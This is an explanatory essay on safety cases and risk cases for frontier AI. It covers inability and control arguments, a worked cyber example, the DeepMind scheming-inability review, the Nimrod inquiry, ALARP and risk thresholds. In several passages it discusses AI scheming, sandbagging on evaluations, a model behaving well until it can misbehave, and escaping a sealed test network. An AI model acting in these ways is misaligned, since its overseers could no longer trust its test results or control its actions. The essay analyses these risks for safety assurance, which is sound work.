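A developer can use four kinds of argument to show that an unacceptable outcome is unlikely. Clymer and colleagues explain them using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond.

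In an inability argument, the company claims that the agent couldn't carry out a serious attack even if a criminal had the model's parameters and nothing restricted its use. In a control argument, the company concedes that the agent could attack a hospital, but argues that the network, the filter and the staff would stop it. To test this, a red team (people who play the part of attackers) looks for ways past the controls, assuming that the agent or its user is trying as hard as possible to cause harm.

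A trustworthiness argument is that the robber could steal the diamond but is firmly committed to obeying the law. The company would argue that the agent reliably refuses to attack hospitals. This is hard to show because a rare input that testers never tried might trigger an attack, or the agent might be behaving well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. In a deference argument, the diamond's owner hires a security manager and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe. The manager stands for an AI adviser that judges other AI systems. The company would then need a trustworthiness argument for the adviser.

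Inability arguments are about inherent risk, because they don't rely on controls. They are also the only arguments of the four that still hold if someone steals the model's parameters and retrains it to stop refusing.

According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers at the time relied mainly on inability arguments to show that their systems couldn't cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move to arguments from control, then trustworthiness, and eventually deference as AI improved. An AI that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities, so developers couldn't honestly make an inability argument for it. Inability arguments about hacking may already no longer work for the most capable models, as OpenAI's "critical" cyber threshold suggests. They remain useful for weaker models and other dangers,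 and control arguments also use the tests behind them.

### An inability argument from top to bottom

The agent is too good at hacking for an inability argument, so suppose the company wants to sell a much weaker early version. Goemans and colleagues provide a template for inability arguments. The scores below are invented.

The company worries that the agent could help someone with no technical training attack a hospital. It prepares 40 exercises in finding flaws and 40 in exploiting them. Untrained people working alone solve about 3 in each set, and cybersecurity apprentices solve about 15. To be cautious, the company sets its limit at 10. It then tests untrained people using the agent, and the agent working alone with tools.

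| Claim, from the top down | Support | Premise that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Neither familiar nor new kinds of attack pose one | The company would notice a new kind of attack in time and act on it |
| Familiar attacks pose no unacceptable risk | The agent can't help with the easiest dangerous attacks | The company has found the easiest ones |
| The agent can't raise an untrained person to an apprentice's level against hospitals | Scores on both sets stay below 10 | The exercises are good stand-ins for real attacks, and 10 is the right limit |
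| Scores stay below 10 however people use the agent | Results from both ways of testing | No other way of using the agent works much better |
| The scores show the agent's full ability | Testers tried many prompts, added tools and trained the agent on the tasks | The testers drew out everything the agent can do, and it didn't hold back |
| People with the agent solved 6 and 4; the agent alone solved 8 and 5 | Test records and an independent check | Nobody made a scoring error |

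The first premise covers attacks that nobody has thought of, so no test can support it. Goemans and colleagues instead rely on a plan to watch for new attacks, revise the case and take the system offline in an emergency. They note that harm may spread faster than the company can respond, and that the company has strong reasons not to withdraw its product. If it has published the model's parameters, it can't withdraw them.

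Testing only the easiest attacks saves a lot of work, and an agent that can't help a beginner with a simple attack probably can't help with a harder one either. But this reasoning covers only increases in skill. An agent that makes nobody more skilled might still let an experienced gang attack ten times as many hospitals, and Goemans and colleagues leave that problem to later research.

The exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player looks for a piece of text hidden in a target system. They are easy to score because the player either finds the text or doesn't. But an exercise is built to have a solution, whereas someone attacking a real hospital doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find. The company also wants to sell the agent, so it might choose exercises that it knows the agent fails. Outside experts could choose them instead. The limit of 10 is also questionable,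 because volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals who expect to be paid.

The hardest premise to support is that the testers drew out the agent's full ability, because a failed test doesn't prove inability. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on people's solutions to similar tasks and then testing it again. If it still fails, that is strong evidence of inability, but the model might be able to solve the task by a method the examples didn't show, or there might be too few examples. Goemans and colleagues add that a government with a secret collection of software flaws could train the model better than the testers can.

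The agent might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that existing models were very unlikely to be capable of it. They expected training on the tasks to expose most sandbagging, unless a model's abilities had jumped suddenly.

Even if every premise is true, the result in this example is weak. The agent's best score was 8, and the limit was 10. If each exercise were an independent attempt, an agent with a true success rate of 25%, exactly at the limit, would score 8 or lower about 30% of the time. A slightly better prompt found later might also raise the score to the limit. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a wide margin of safety. Testers can measure that margin with easier versions of the dangerous task, since an agent that fails even those is far from dangerous.

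The result also can't show that the chance of a disaster is below one in ten million per year. Goemans and colleagues don't define "unacceptable" numerically because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical limit.

### Can the scope be too narrow?

A narrow claim is easier to prove than a broad one. The company could write a convincing case for the agent in its sealed network and leave out the customers who connect it to their own databases. Buhl and colleagues accept that developers may have to restrict the scope, because nobody can assess every risk of a system that millions of people use for any purpose. The danger is that readers forget the case argues the system is safe only under the conditions it covers.

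A published case shows how much can depend on the scope. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm through scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on six outside reviewers who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests. But they couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case didn't define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.

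Buhl and colleagues propose that developers list in the safety case which changes it covers and which require a new case. This is harder for a company that builds on someone else's model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the supplier may update the model without notice. The company's safety case could then describe an outdated version of its system.

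### Weak links

In many safety cases, each claim depends on the ones below it. Touzet and colleagues note that high confidence in the top claim requires extremely high confidence in every sub-claim. If a case has ten independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

One such premise in DeepMind's case was that a scheming AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. DeepMind used tests to argue that Gemini didn't have both this stealth and enough awareness of its own situation. The reviewers looked for severe harm that hadn't required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders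 in 45 minutes and cost it over $460 million.

Both were accidents, and only the first exceeds the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Still, the CrowdStrike failure shows that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage. An AI with access to the same kind of update system might not need to hide for long. If the premise is false, Gemini's poor results on a stealth test don't show that it is harmless, however well DeepMind ran the test.

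One way to guard against a flaw in one argument is to give two, each strong enough by itself. The company might argue that the early agent can't write a working attack and that, even if it could, it couldn't get out of the sealed network. The second argument helps less if the same mistake could make both arguments wrong, such as testers underestimating the agent's hacking skill in general.

Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that a risk estimate built from many steps, like a safety case, needs every step to be right. The chance that one step is wrong is therefore not a reason to replace safety cases with risk models.

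Reviewers can look for weaknesses in the argument by listing defeaters, which are reasons it might fail. In the DeepMind review, two people each took one branch of the argument, questioned every step, and then criticised each other's work. The team also wrote counter-cases, or arguments for the opposite conclusion. Counter-cases are useful because authors tend to favour the conclusion they want. For the same reason, Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write an opposing "risk case".

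A long list of defeaters doesn't guarantee a thorough search, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that superficial ones can inflate confidence in a case. A company could raise ten weak doubts, dismiss them all and appear rigorous. The paper proposes recording why someone raised each defeater, how much it could damage the argument and, if it was dismissed, the reasons, so that reviewers can check the dismissals.

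### Routes to harm that nobody mapped

A safety case can be convincing without describing how harm would happen. The inability argument above uses exercise scores as a proxy for attacks on hospitals, so no step includes software that several hospitals share or backups that fail. Touzet and colleagues argue that using proxies in this way makes safety cases especially unsuitable for mapping risks. They also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's concern that a persuasive argument can stop people from looking for failures it doesn't cover.

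Touzet and colleagues recommend using a risk model as evidence within a safety case. If the company claims to have identified and estimated all the key hazards, it can support the claim with the scenarios and probabilities from its risk assessment. The shared hospital software would then appear in the case, and a reader could ask what the company has done about it.

Searching for defeaters helps less when the authors have missed a hazard, because reviewers then have no claim about it to attack. The DeepMind reviewers therefore mapped routes to harm themselves before comparing them with the company's. In some of these routes, one model weakens Google's safety systems without causing immediate damage, and a later model exploits the weakness. A case about one model might easily overlook such a route, although reviewers can miss routes too.

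### What have AI safety cases left out?

Some safety engineers think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026) makes this criticism of work by Clymer, Buhl, Goemans and others. AI developers who don't use the methods of safety-critical industries can't cite those industries' record as a reason to trust their own safety cases.

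Critics mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. Aviation engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI developers mostly train a model first and then argue that it is safe because tests found no serious problem. A full case for the agent would start with decisions made before training, such as whether to include attack programs in the training data, and continue until the company retired the agent.

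This criticism applies to Clymer and colleagues, who concentrate on deployment decisions. It applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend starting the case during development and updating it after release, for example by checking whether a safeguard works as often as the case predicted. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* acknowledges this recommendation but considers the discussion of it too brief.

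Hazard analysis is another gap. Safety engineers identify hazards systematically and log each one, along with what the company is doing about it. Clymer and colleagues begin with catastrophes, which makes it unclear how to treat smaller problems that have the same cause. If an agent sometimes pursued the wrong goal, a safety engineer would log the problem the first time the agent deleted the wrong file. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* asks whether, under Clymer and colleagues' approach, the problem would become a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage.

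The critique also finds errors in how AI researchers use the notation. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Goal structuring notation allows this, but the reasoning is flawed. The evidence is a plan for monitoring attacks, which may show that the company would notice a new kind of attack but not that there won't be one.

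Habli and colleagues report that other industries adopted safety cases because they seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Buhl and colleagues also find little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review highlighted how safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety.

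AI could make safety cases more of a paperwork exercise. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, because they couldn't have written it otherwise. A language model can now produce a coherent case that nobody at the company understands. The paper proposes that the person making the safety decision also write a statement of what they understand and what they don't. Others could test that statement by asking the person to explain the system, predict its behaviour and challenge the argument. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

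Habli, who co-wrote the March 2026 critique, and his colleagues at the University of York propose a broader kind of safety case. They call it the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and it covers the whole system in which people use an AI model. It has four connected parts. If a hospital used the agent to check its own computers, they might cover the following:

- The ethics argument weighs safety against other values. Watching every session protects outsiders, but it also lets the company's staff see the hospital's private data.
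- The system safety argument covers the model's surroundings, such as the hospital's network, its backups and the people who act on the agent's findings.
- The argument for purpose-specific models covers any model trained for one job, such as a filter that detects suspicious requests. It has to justify the training data and the acceptable error rate.
- The argument for general-purpose models covers the language model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

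The inability argument for the early agent would belong in the fourth part. The system safety argument would have to cover what happens if the agent wrongly reports that a computer is secure and the hospital then cancels its usual checks, because the inability argument doesn't address that.

A broader case also needs information from more organisations. The hospital knows its backups and staff, but only the developer has tested the model thoroughly. Barrett and colleagues think that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model alone, which they could include in their own, but developers of the most capable models do not currently provide one.

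## What does a risk case argue, and is it different from a safety case?

A safety case has to end with the claim that the system is safe. Some engineers and AI researchers think this leads its writers to look for the wrong things, and have proposed a "risk case" to replace or accompany it, though they don't all mean the same document. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated the loss of a British military aircraft, wanted to recast the safety case so that its writers would look for danger. Clymer and colleagues want independent experts to write a case against the system. In this section, a risk case is an argument that the residual risk is acceptable.

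### Haddon-Cave's risk case

On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot-air pipe in a part of the fuselage the crew couldn't get to.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which its original manufacturers had completed by 2005. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator that the Ministry of Defence set up after the accident, goes through the errors in it:

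- The case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the zone where the fire started. That zone had neither.
- It stated that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started. In fact, the pipe was routinely in use throughout the flight.
- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. In 1988, there had been 30 such leaks in a single year.
- It left 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.

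The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have corrected the errors about the pipe and the leaks. But *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) says they had no part in writing the case, and very few of them knew it existed. The organisations that worked on it assumed the Nimrod was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so they thought they were writing down something they already knew.

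In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his report on the loss, Haddon-Cave recommended the name "risk case" to show that the document is "about managing risk, not assuming safety". He also wanted the armed forces to write these cases themselves, keep them short and give maintainers and operators a major role. He wanted to keep the method, which he calls "invaluable". He defines a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). This is still an argument for flying the aircraft, so it is close to the meaning of "risk case" used here.

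The new name didn't last. In 2009, the defence secretary promised regulations on "platform risk cases". The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* records the promise as kept, but the regulations it cites are about "air system safety cases" and "safety case principles". Other reforms went further, such as making named officers responsible for the risk to life from each aircraft. So the Nimrod reforms don't show whether a new name alone would have changed what writers looked for.

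### The case against the system

Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts make a risk case, arguing that the risks are unacceptable, while the developer makes a safety case. The people deciding about deployment would consider both. The risk case is like the prosecution in a criminal trial, and the safety case is like the defence. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an assessment by experts from many countries, repeats the idea.

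For the agent that finds security flaws, the experts might point out that a gang could hire a customer with a genuine identity to run its attacks, or that the testers who failed to get out of the sealed network had only a week to try. A good objection to one important premise would be enough to send the safety case back to the company, even without proof that an attack will happen.

The comparison with a trial is misleading about the burden of proof. A criminal court acquits the defendant if the prosecution fails, whereas the developer of a dangerous system has to show that it is safe. The Military Aviation Authority, which also compares a safety case to a legal case, makes the same exception. A weak case against the agent is poor evidence that the agent is safe, because the experts may have had too little time, or the company may not have let them test the model without its filter.

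### The premises of a residual-risk case

A risk case that argues for accepting the residual risk has five premises:

1. The company has identified the hazards.
2. The controls work as stated.
3. The remaining risk is of a given size.
4. A risk of that size is tolerable.
5. A named person accepts it.

The hazards come mainly from the risk assessment, but the company also has to look for them in its own records. Before the accident, people had seen fuel escape from a Nimrod's valve during mid-air refuelling, run back along the outside and re-enter the fuselage, but the safety case missed this hazard. The company selling the agent might have similar evidence in its support tickets, such as a customer's complaint that the agent had tried to contact an unfamiliar server.

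To support the second premise, the company has to show that each control exists everywhere it is supposed to and works as well in use as it did in testing. The Nimrod's fire suppression system fails the first check. The agent's filter might also fail it, by covering the public product but not a version that the company's engineers use internally. An attacker who stole an engineer's password would then never encounter the filter.

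The third premise combines the hazards and the controls. Suppose an assessor expects that, without controls, criminals would use the agent in two successful attacks on hospitals per year. If the controls prevent 95% of these attacks, the residual risk is 0.1 attacks per year, or one every ten years on average. If they prevent only 90%, it is one every five years. Overestimating the controls' effectiveness by five percentage points would therefore make the true residual risk twice the estimate, so the company should report a range and explain what would move the true figure towards either end.

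Deciding whether one attack every ten years is tolerable requires a standard from outside the calculation, such as a numerical limit set by a regulator.

Acceptance differs from the other premises because it is an action, not evidence about the agent. A director's signature can't make faulty controls work, but it does mean that someone with the authority to refuse has to read the case and answer for the decision. British defence policy gives this job to "duty holders", and the Military Aviation Authority is organisationally separate from them, so that nobody both writes and approves a safety case. But a signature can be a formality. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session.

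### As low as reasonably practicable

British law usually expects the people responsible for a risk to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, even if it is already below some limit. The Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, traces the rule to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. Under that judgment, a mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a safety measure only by showing that these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

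Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously wouldn't be. Most decisions fall between these extremes, and the Health and Safety Executive has no formula for them. The greater the risk, the more the cost of a safety measure can exceed its benefit before the owner may refuse to adopt it.

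Suppose the agent's residual risk is 0.1 attacks per year, and each attack does $40 million of damage. Having staff approve every attack program before the agent runs it would halve the risk, preventing an average of $2 million of damage per year, but would cost $3 million per year. The company would reject this measure under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but would probably have to adopt it under the British rule, because one and a half times the benefit is hardly a grossly disproportionate cost. If the measure cost $200 million per year, the company could almost certainly refuse.

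Under a fixed limit, a company can stop adding controls once the risk is below the limit, but the British rule requires it to keep looking for further ones. A risk case that follows the rule therefore has to explain which controls the company rejected and why. A reader who thinks human approval would cost much less than the company estimates can then challenge the decision to reject it.

The rule doesn't require every possible control, and the Health and Safety Executive accepts that harm will sometimes occur even when a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. A risk can therefore satisfy the rule and still be too high. If the agent would cause a hospital attack every month even with every affordable control, the company could satisfy the rule by adding those controls, but few people would want it to sell the agent. The Military Aviation Authority deals with this by requiring duty holders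 to ensure that a risk is both as low as reasonably practicable and tolerable.

The rule is difficult to apply to AI. British inspectors usually decide whether a risk is low enough by comparing the controls with recognised good practice. A stricter standard doesn't count as good practice just because a few companies have adopted it, so one careful AI developer wouldn't automatically set the standard for the rest. When a technology is too new to have established practice, the company has to compare the risk directly with the cost of reducing it. That comparison is unreliable if the risk estimate is very uncertain. If the benefit of human approval could be anywhere from $20,000 to $200 million per year, requiring it at a cost of $3 million could be far too expensive or well worth the money.

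The rule also has critics in the industries that already use it. In 2025, a taskforce on British nuclear regulation recommended a test of proportionality, under which a measure's cost would not have to be grossly disproportionate for a company to refuse it. Burges Salmon, a law firm that had proposed essentially the same test, welcomed the recommendation. Such a test would make it easier for the company selling the agent to refuse the $3 million measure.

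### Is a risk case just a safety case?

Nuclear safety cases arguably already include all of this. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a safety case to identify hazards systematically and explain explicitly why the risks are as low as reasonably practicable (*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, 2022). The Health Foundation, a British charity, published a review of safety cases in six industries that found much the same structure. The core of a typical safety case was an argument that its writers had identified all the risks, put appropriate controls in place and arranged to monitor them.

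The ISO/IEC definition of safety supports this objection, because under it a safe system is one whose residual risk is tolerable. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York, took a similar view during the Nimrod inquiry. Haddon-Cave reports that they thought a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and should point out where more work was needed. They wanted to change what safety cases argued without inventing a new kind of document.

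A risk case, however, requires the company to estimate how much risk remains or admit that it has no estimate. In an inability argument about the early version of the agent, the company can go from exercise scores to "no unacceptable cyber risk" without making that estimate. A risk case that did this would be missing its third premise, and a reader would notice the gap.

Risk cases and safety cases can also reach different conclusions. Suppose criminals are attacking a region's hospitals, and only an AI agent can find the flaw they are exploiting quickly enough to stop them. To do so, it needs access to the live network, where it might crash a hospital's systems. A health minister could accept that danger for two days because leaving the flaw open would be worse. A risk case can state this conclusion directly, while a safety case would have to call the arrangement "safe", which most readers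 would misunderstand. Even so, safety cases can allow for such decisions. The Military Aviation Authority expects a good safety case to help commanders decide when to accept extra risk for an operational benefit.

Risk cases and safety cases seem to differ more in what their writers must document than in their logic. Where a regulator already requires the document to cover the hazards, the controls and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk, calling it a risk case adds little. AI developers have more freedom to choose what their safety cases contain, so the five premises are useful to them as a checklist of what a safety case might have left out.

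### Leveson's objection

In both kinds of case, the company wants to reach a particular conclusion. Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer mentioned earlier, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases therefore encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and ignore evidence against it. She uses "safety case" narrowly, to mean an argument for why a system is safe.

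Two honest, competent engineers could read the same records differently because they have different tasks. An engineer who has to show that the agent's test network is sealed would see twenty failed escape attempts as good evidence and a strange entry in the network log as a recording error. An engineer who has to find a way out of the network would start with that log entry.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts that a good safety case must also examine why a system may be unsafe. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion among safety engineers, Matthew Squair (2014) went further and wrote that he would have more faith in a case that argued why the system was unsafe. He thinks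 engineers should treat a safety case like a scientific hypothesis and accept it only after someone has challenged it with independent methods and evidence.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore safety case system as a British regulator, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agrees that confirmation bias is a problem, but thinks the answer is a regulator that challenges each case rigorously, as British and Australian offshore regulators do. He also disputes Leveson's statement, for which she gave no source, that offshore oil and some other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. Wilkinson says the North Sea figures don't support this. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the system started, so they can't be used to compare the periods before and after.

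Wilkinson also cites a 2003 literature review for the British regulator, which found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. For some companies, writing one was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. The review found mixed views on whether safety cases improved safety culture. This is some evidence that writing a safety case can uncover hazards. But the review studied perceived benefits, so it can't show how many accidents safety cases prevented.

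A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another discussion among safety engineers, saw no sign of systematic bias among the assessors he knew. They approached their work the same way under safety case rules as in civil aviation, and some companies submitted the same arguments for the same equipment in both. This is one person's experience, and it is more about the assessors than the people who write the cases.

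Replacing "safe" with "acceptable" does little to answer Leveson's objection. An engineer who wants to sell the agent can be just as biased when estimating the residual risk, for example by choosing the most favourable test of the filter. The five premises make such choices easier for a reader to find, but they don't give the engineer a reason to look for the strange log entry, whereas an independent expert writing the case against the agent has one.

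### Greenblatt's argument for risk reports

In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt applied a similar objection to AI companies in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He proposes that a company publish the evidence on how much catastrophic risk it poses now and in the near future, without having to argue that its models are safe. Such a risk report would cover security incidents, cases of models misbehaving, employees' views and whether the company had kept its safety commitments. It would also state where the evidence is too weak to rule out a danger. Readers should be able to use the report to estimate the risk themselves. Developers have since published documents called risk reports.

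Greenblatt expects safety cases to distort researchers' judgement by making them think about why a model is safe. He thinks this would be worse at an AI company, which would probably go ahead even without a good case, so its staff would write a bad one that made the company look as good as possible. He also doubts that companies will produce sound safety cases for the dangers he worries about most. Experts disagree so much about those dangers that he thinks evidence would be more useful to them than a company's conclusion. Nor does he think it would be enough to check whether a company had followed its own safety policy, because he considers the existing policies weak and vague.

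He also presents a serious argument against his proposal. Evidence on advanced AI will probably be sparse, and companies can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. If companies have to argue for safety and fail, the natural conclusion is that they should pause. If they only have to report what they know, people might conclude from the same lack of evidence that there is no compelling sign of danger and the companies can continue.

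Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof. But he doesn't expect news of a company's poor safety case to lead to strong action, and he thinks that a focus on safety cases would make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. He suggests a compromise in which the risk report includes the company's safety case along with criticism of it. The company would also disclose when it can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety.

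One reader replied that the format would have little effect, because researchers reluctant to write about extreme dangers in a safety case would be just as reluctant in a risk report. That is plausible if only the title changes, but Greenblatt's proposal also changes the contents. An employee who has to list every security incident finds it harder to leave out an embarrassing one. Greenblatt concedes that there could still be strong pressure to play down concerns.

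Another commenter pointed out that safety cases will probably accompany new models, whereas a company can publish a risk report at any time. If a company uses a dangerous model internally for months before selling it, a risk report can cover that period, while a safety case for the product might not exist yet.

Greenblatt's argument is weaker if someone evaluates safety cases and restricts a company's research when its safety is in doubt, a possibility one commenter raised. The company would then have a reason to write a case that could survive criticism, as offshore oil companies do under the system Wilkinson describes. A risk report would still help the evaluator, who could compare the company's argument with evidence the company might have preferred to leave out.

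## How much residual risk is acceptable?

An evaluator who trusts the company's risk estimate must still decide how much risk is acceptable before saying whether the company may sell the agent. In the earlier example, the residual risk was one successful attack on a hospital every ten years. Two people who agreed on every fact about the agent and its controls would reach different decisions if one would tolerate an attack every five years and the other only one every fifty.

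An argument that the residual risk is acceptable needs a risk threshold as a premise. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends setting the threshold before estimating the risk, because a company that already has its estimate has a strong incentive to call that level acceptable.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, while a capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. For the agent, a risk threshold might be 0.05 successful attacks on hospitals per year, and a capability threshold might be solving 20 of the 40 exercises in exploiting flaws.

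Developers mostly use capability thresholds, since they can measure a test score more reliably than the chance of an attack. Koessler and colleagues propose deriving the capability threshold from a risk threshold. Suppose a company accepts at most 0.05 successful attacks per year, and its controls stop 95% of attacks. Its risk model predicts one successful attack per year without controls if the agent solves 20 test exercises, and two if it solves 30. With the controls, the residual risk at 20 exercises is 0.05 attacks per year, so 20 is the capability threshold for these controls. An agent that solves 30 would need controls that stop 97.5% of attacks.

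Without a risk model, nobody can tell whether a threshold of 20 exercises is too high or too low. The threshold can also become outdated while the agent stays the same. If the number of criminal gangs doubles, the residual risk at 20 exercises rises to 0.1, but the test score doesn't change.

Koessler and colleagues still want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because risk estimates are uncertain. A strict risk limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest that exceeding the limit could instead require the company to run more tests or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. This is reasonable when an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, but the limit is weak if a company can exceed it by notifying its own board.

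### What other industries accept

Regulators in older industries often state their risk limits as numbers. The figures below for American reactors come from *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of AI with four other industries. The rest come from Koessler and colleagues.

| Industry | Event | Limit on its probability | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | Flight-hour |
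| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | A large release of radioactivity | 1 in 1 million | Reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | Plant-year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000; acceptable at 1 in 1 million | Year |
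| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion | Year |

Between the two British nuclear figures, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The last two rows cover accidents of the same size, yet the Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few worked them out from costs and benefits. So if an AI regulator copied one of these figures, the precedent might not do much to justify it.

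### Why the units have to match

The aviation limit is numerically 100,000 times lower than the American limit on core damage, but it applies per flight hour rather than per year. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, it works out to 3 in a million per year, about 33 times stricter than the reactor's limit. The events also differ, because core damage may harm nobody outside the plant. The limit for a large release of radioactivity is stricter than the airliner's annual limit.

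Applying the aviation figure to AI could allow far too much risk. Suppose a regulator allowed each copy of the agent a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe per hour of operation. If 100,000 copies ran day and night, they would operate for 876 million hours a year, and the regulator would be allowing an average of nearly one catastrophe a year.

The total risk allowed also depends on whether a limit applies to each danger separately or to all of them together. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and the blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same as the old limits combined. If the agent's company had a limit of 0.05 attacks per year for each type of attack, it could raise its total allowance by dividing ransomware into more types.

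### Figures suggested for AI

Clymer and colleagues use a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per deployment as an illustrative limit. If a company released five systems a year for ten years, each exactly at that limit, and the risks were independent, it would have about a 5% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

Ryan Greenblatt, who argued for risk reports, avoids this problem by setting a limit for a company's whole lifetime. He suggests that a "high-assurance" safety case might have to show that the company has less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. With the same 50 releases, each could add only about 0.005%, a twentieth of the figure in Clymer and colleagues' illustration. Greenblatt's number is a guess at the risk most people's moral views would roughly allow, and he has some sympathy for 1%. He acknowledges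 that a limit for each company makes little sense, because the total risk would grow with the number of companies, and would prefer a shared limit of about 0.25% for the whole industry.

The example from Buhl and colleagues, a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event with at least 1,000 deaths, is far stricter than Greenblatt's limit. Over 20 years, a system at that limit would have a two-in-a-million chance of causing such an event. Under Greenblatt's limit, a company could have more than 1,000 times that chance of causing a much worse outcome. Neither number comes from a regulator, and using both would be hard to defend.

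People also disagree about the risk estimates they would compare with such a limit. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone at more than 10% over the next decade, according to Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*. That is over 40 times Greenblatt's budget for the industry. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor quoted in the same article, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific". If Abbass is right, nobody can yet use a numerical limit on this risk to decide anything, though the limit would still show what a developer needed to prove.

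More recently, OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting capability through shared standards for how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Before passing a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Perplexity also doesn't measure how likely an attack on a hospital is, so someone would still need a risk model to justify the limit.

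### What developers commit to

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the safety policies that 12 companies later published. They scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A single researcher gave each initial score, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

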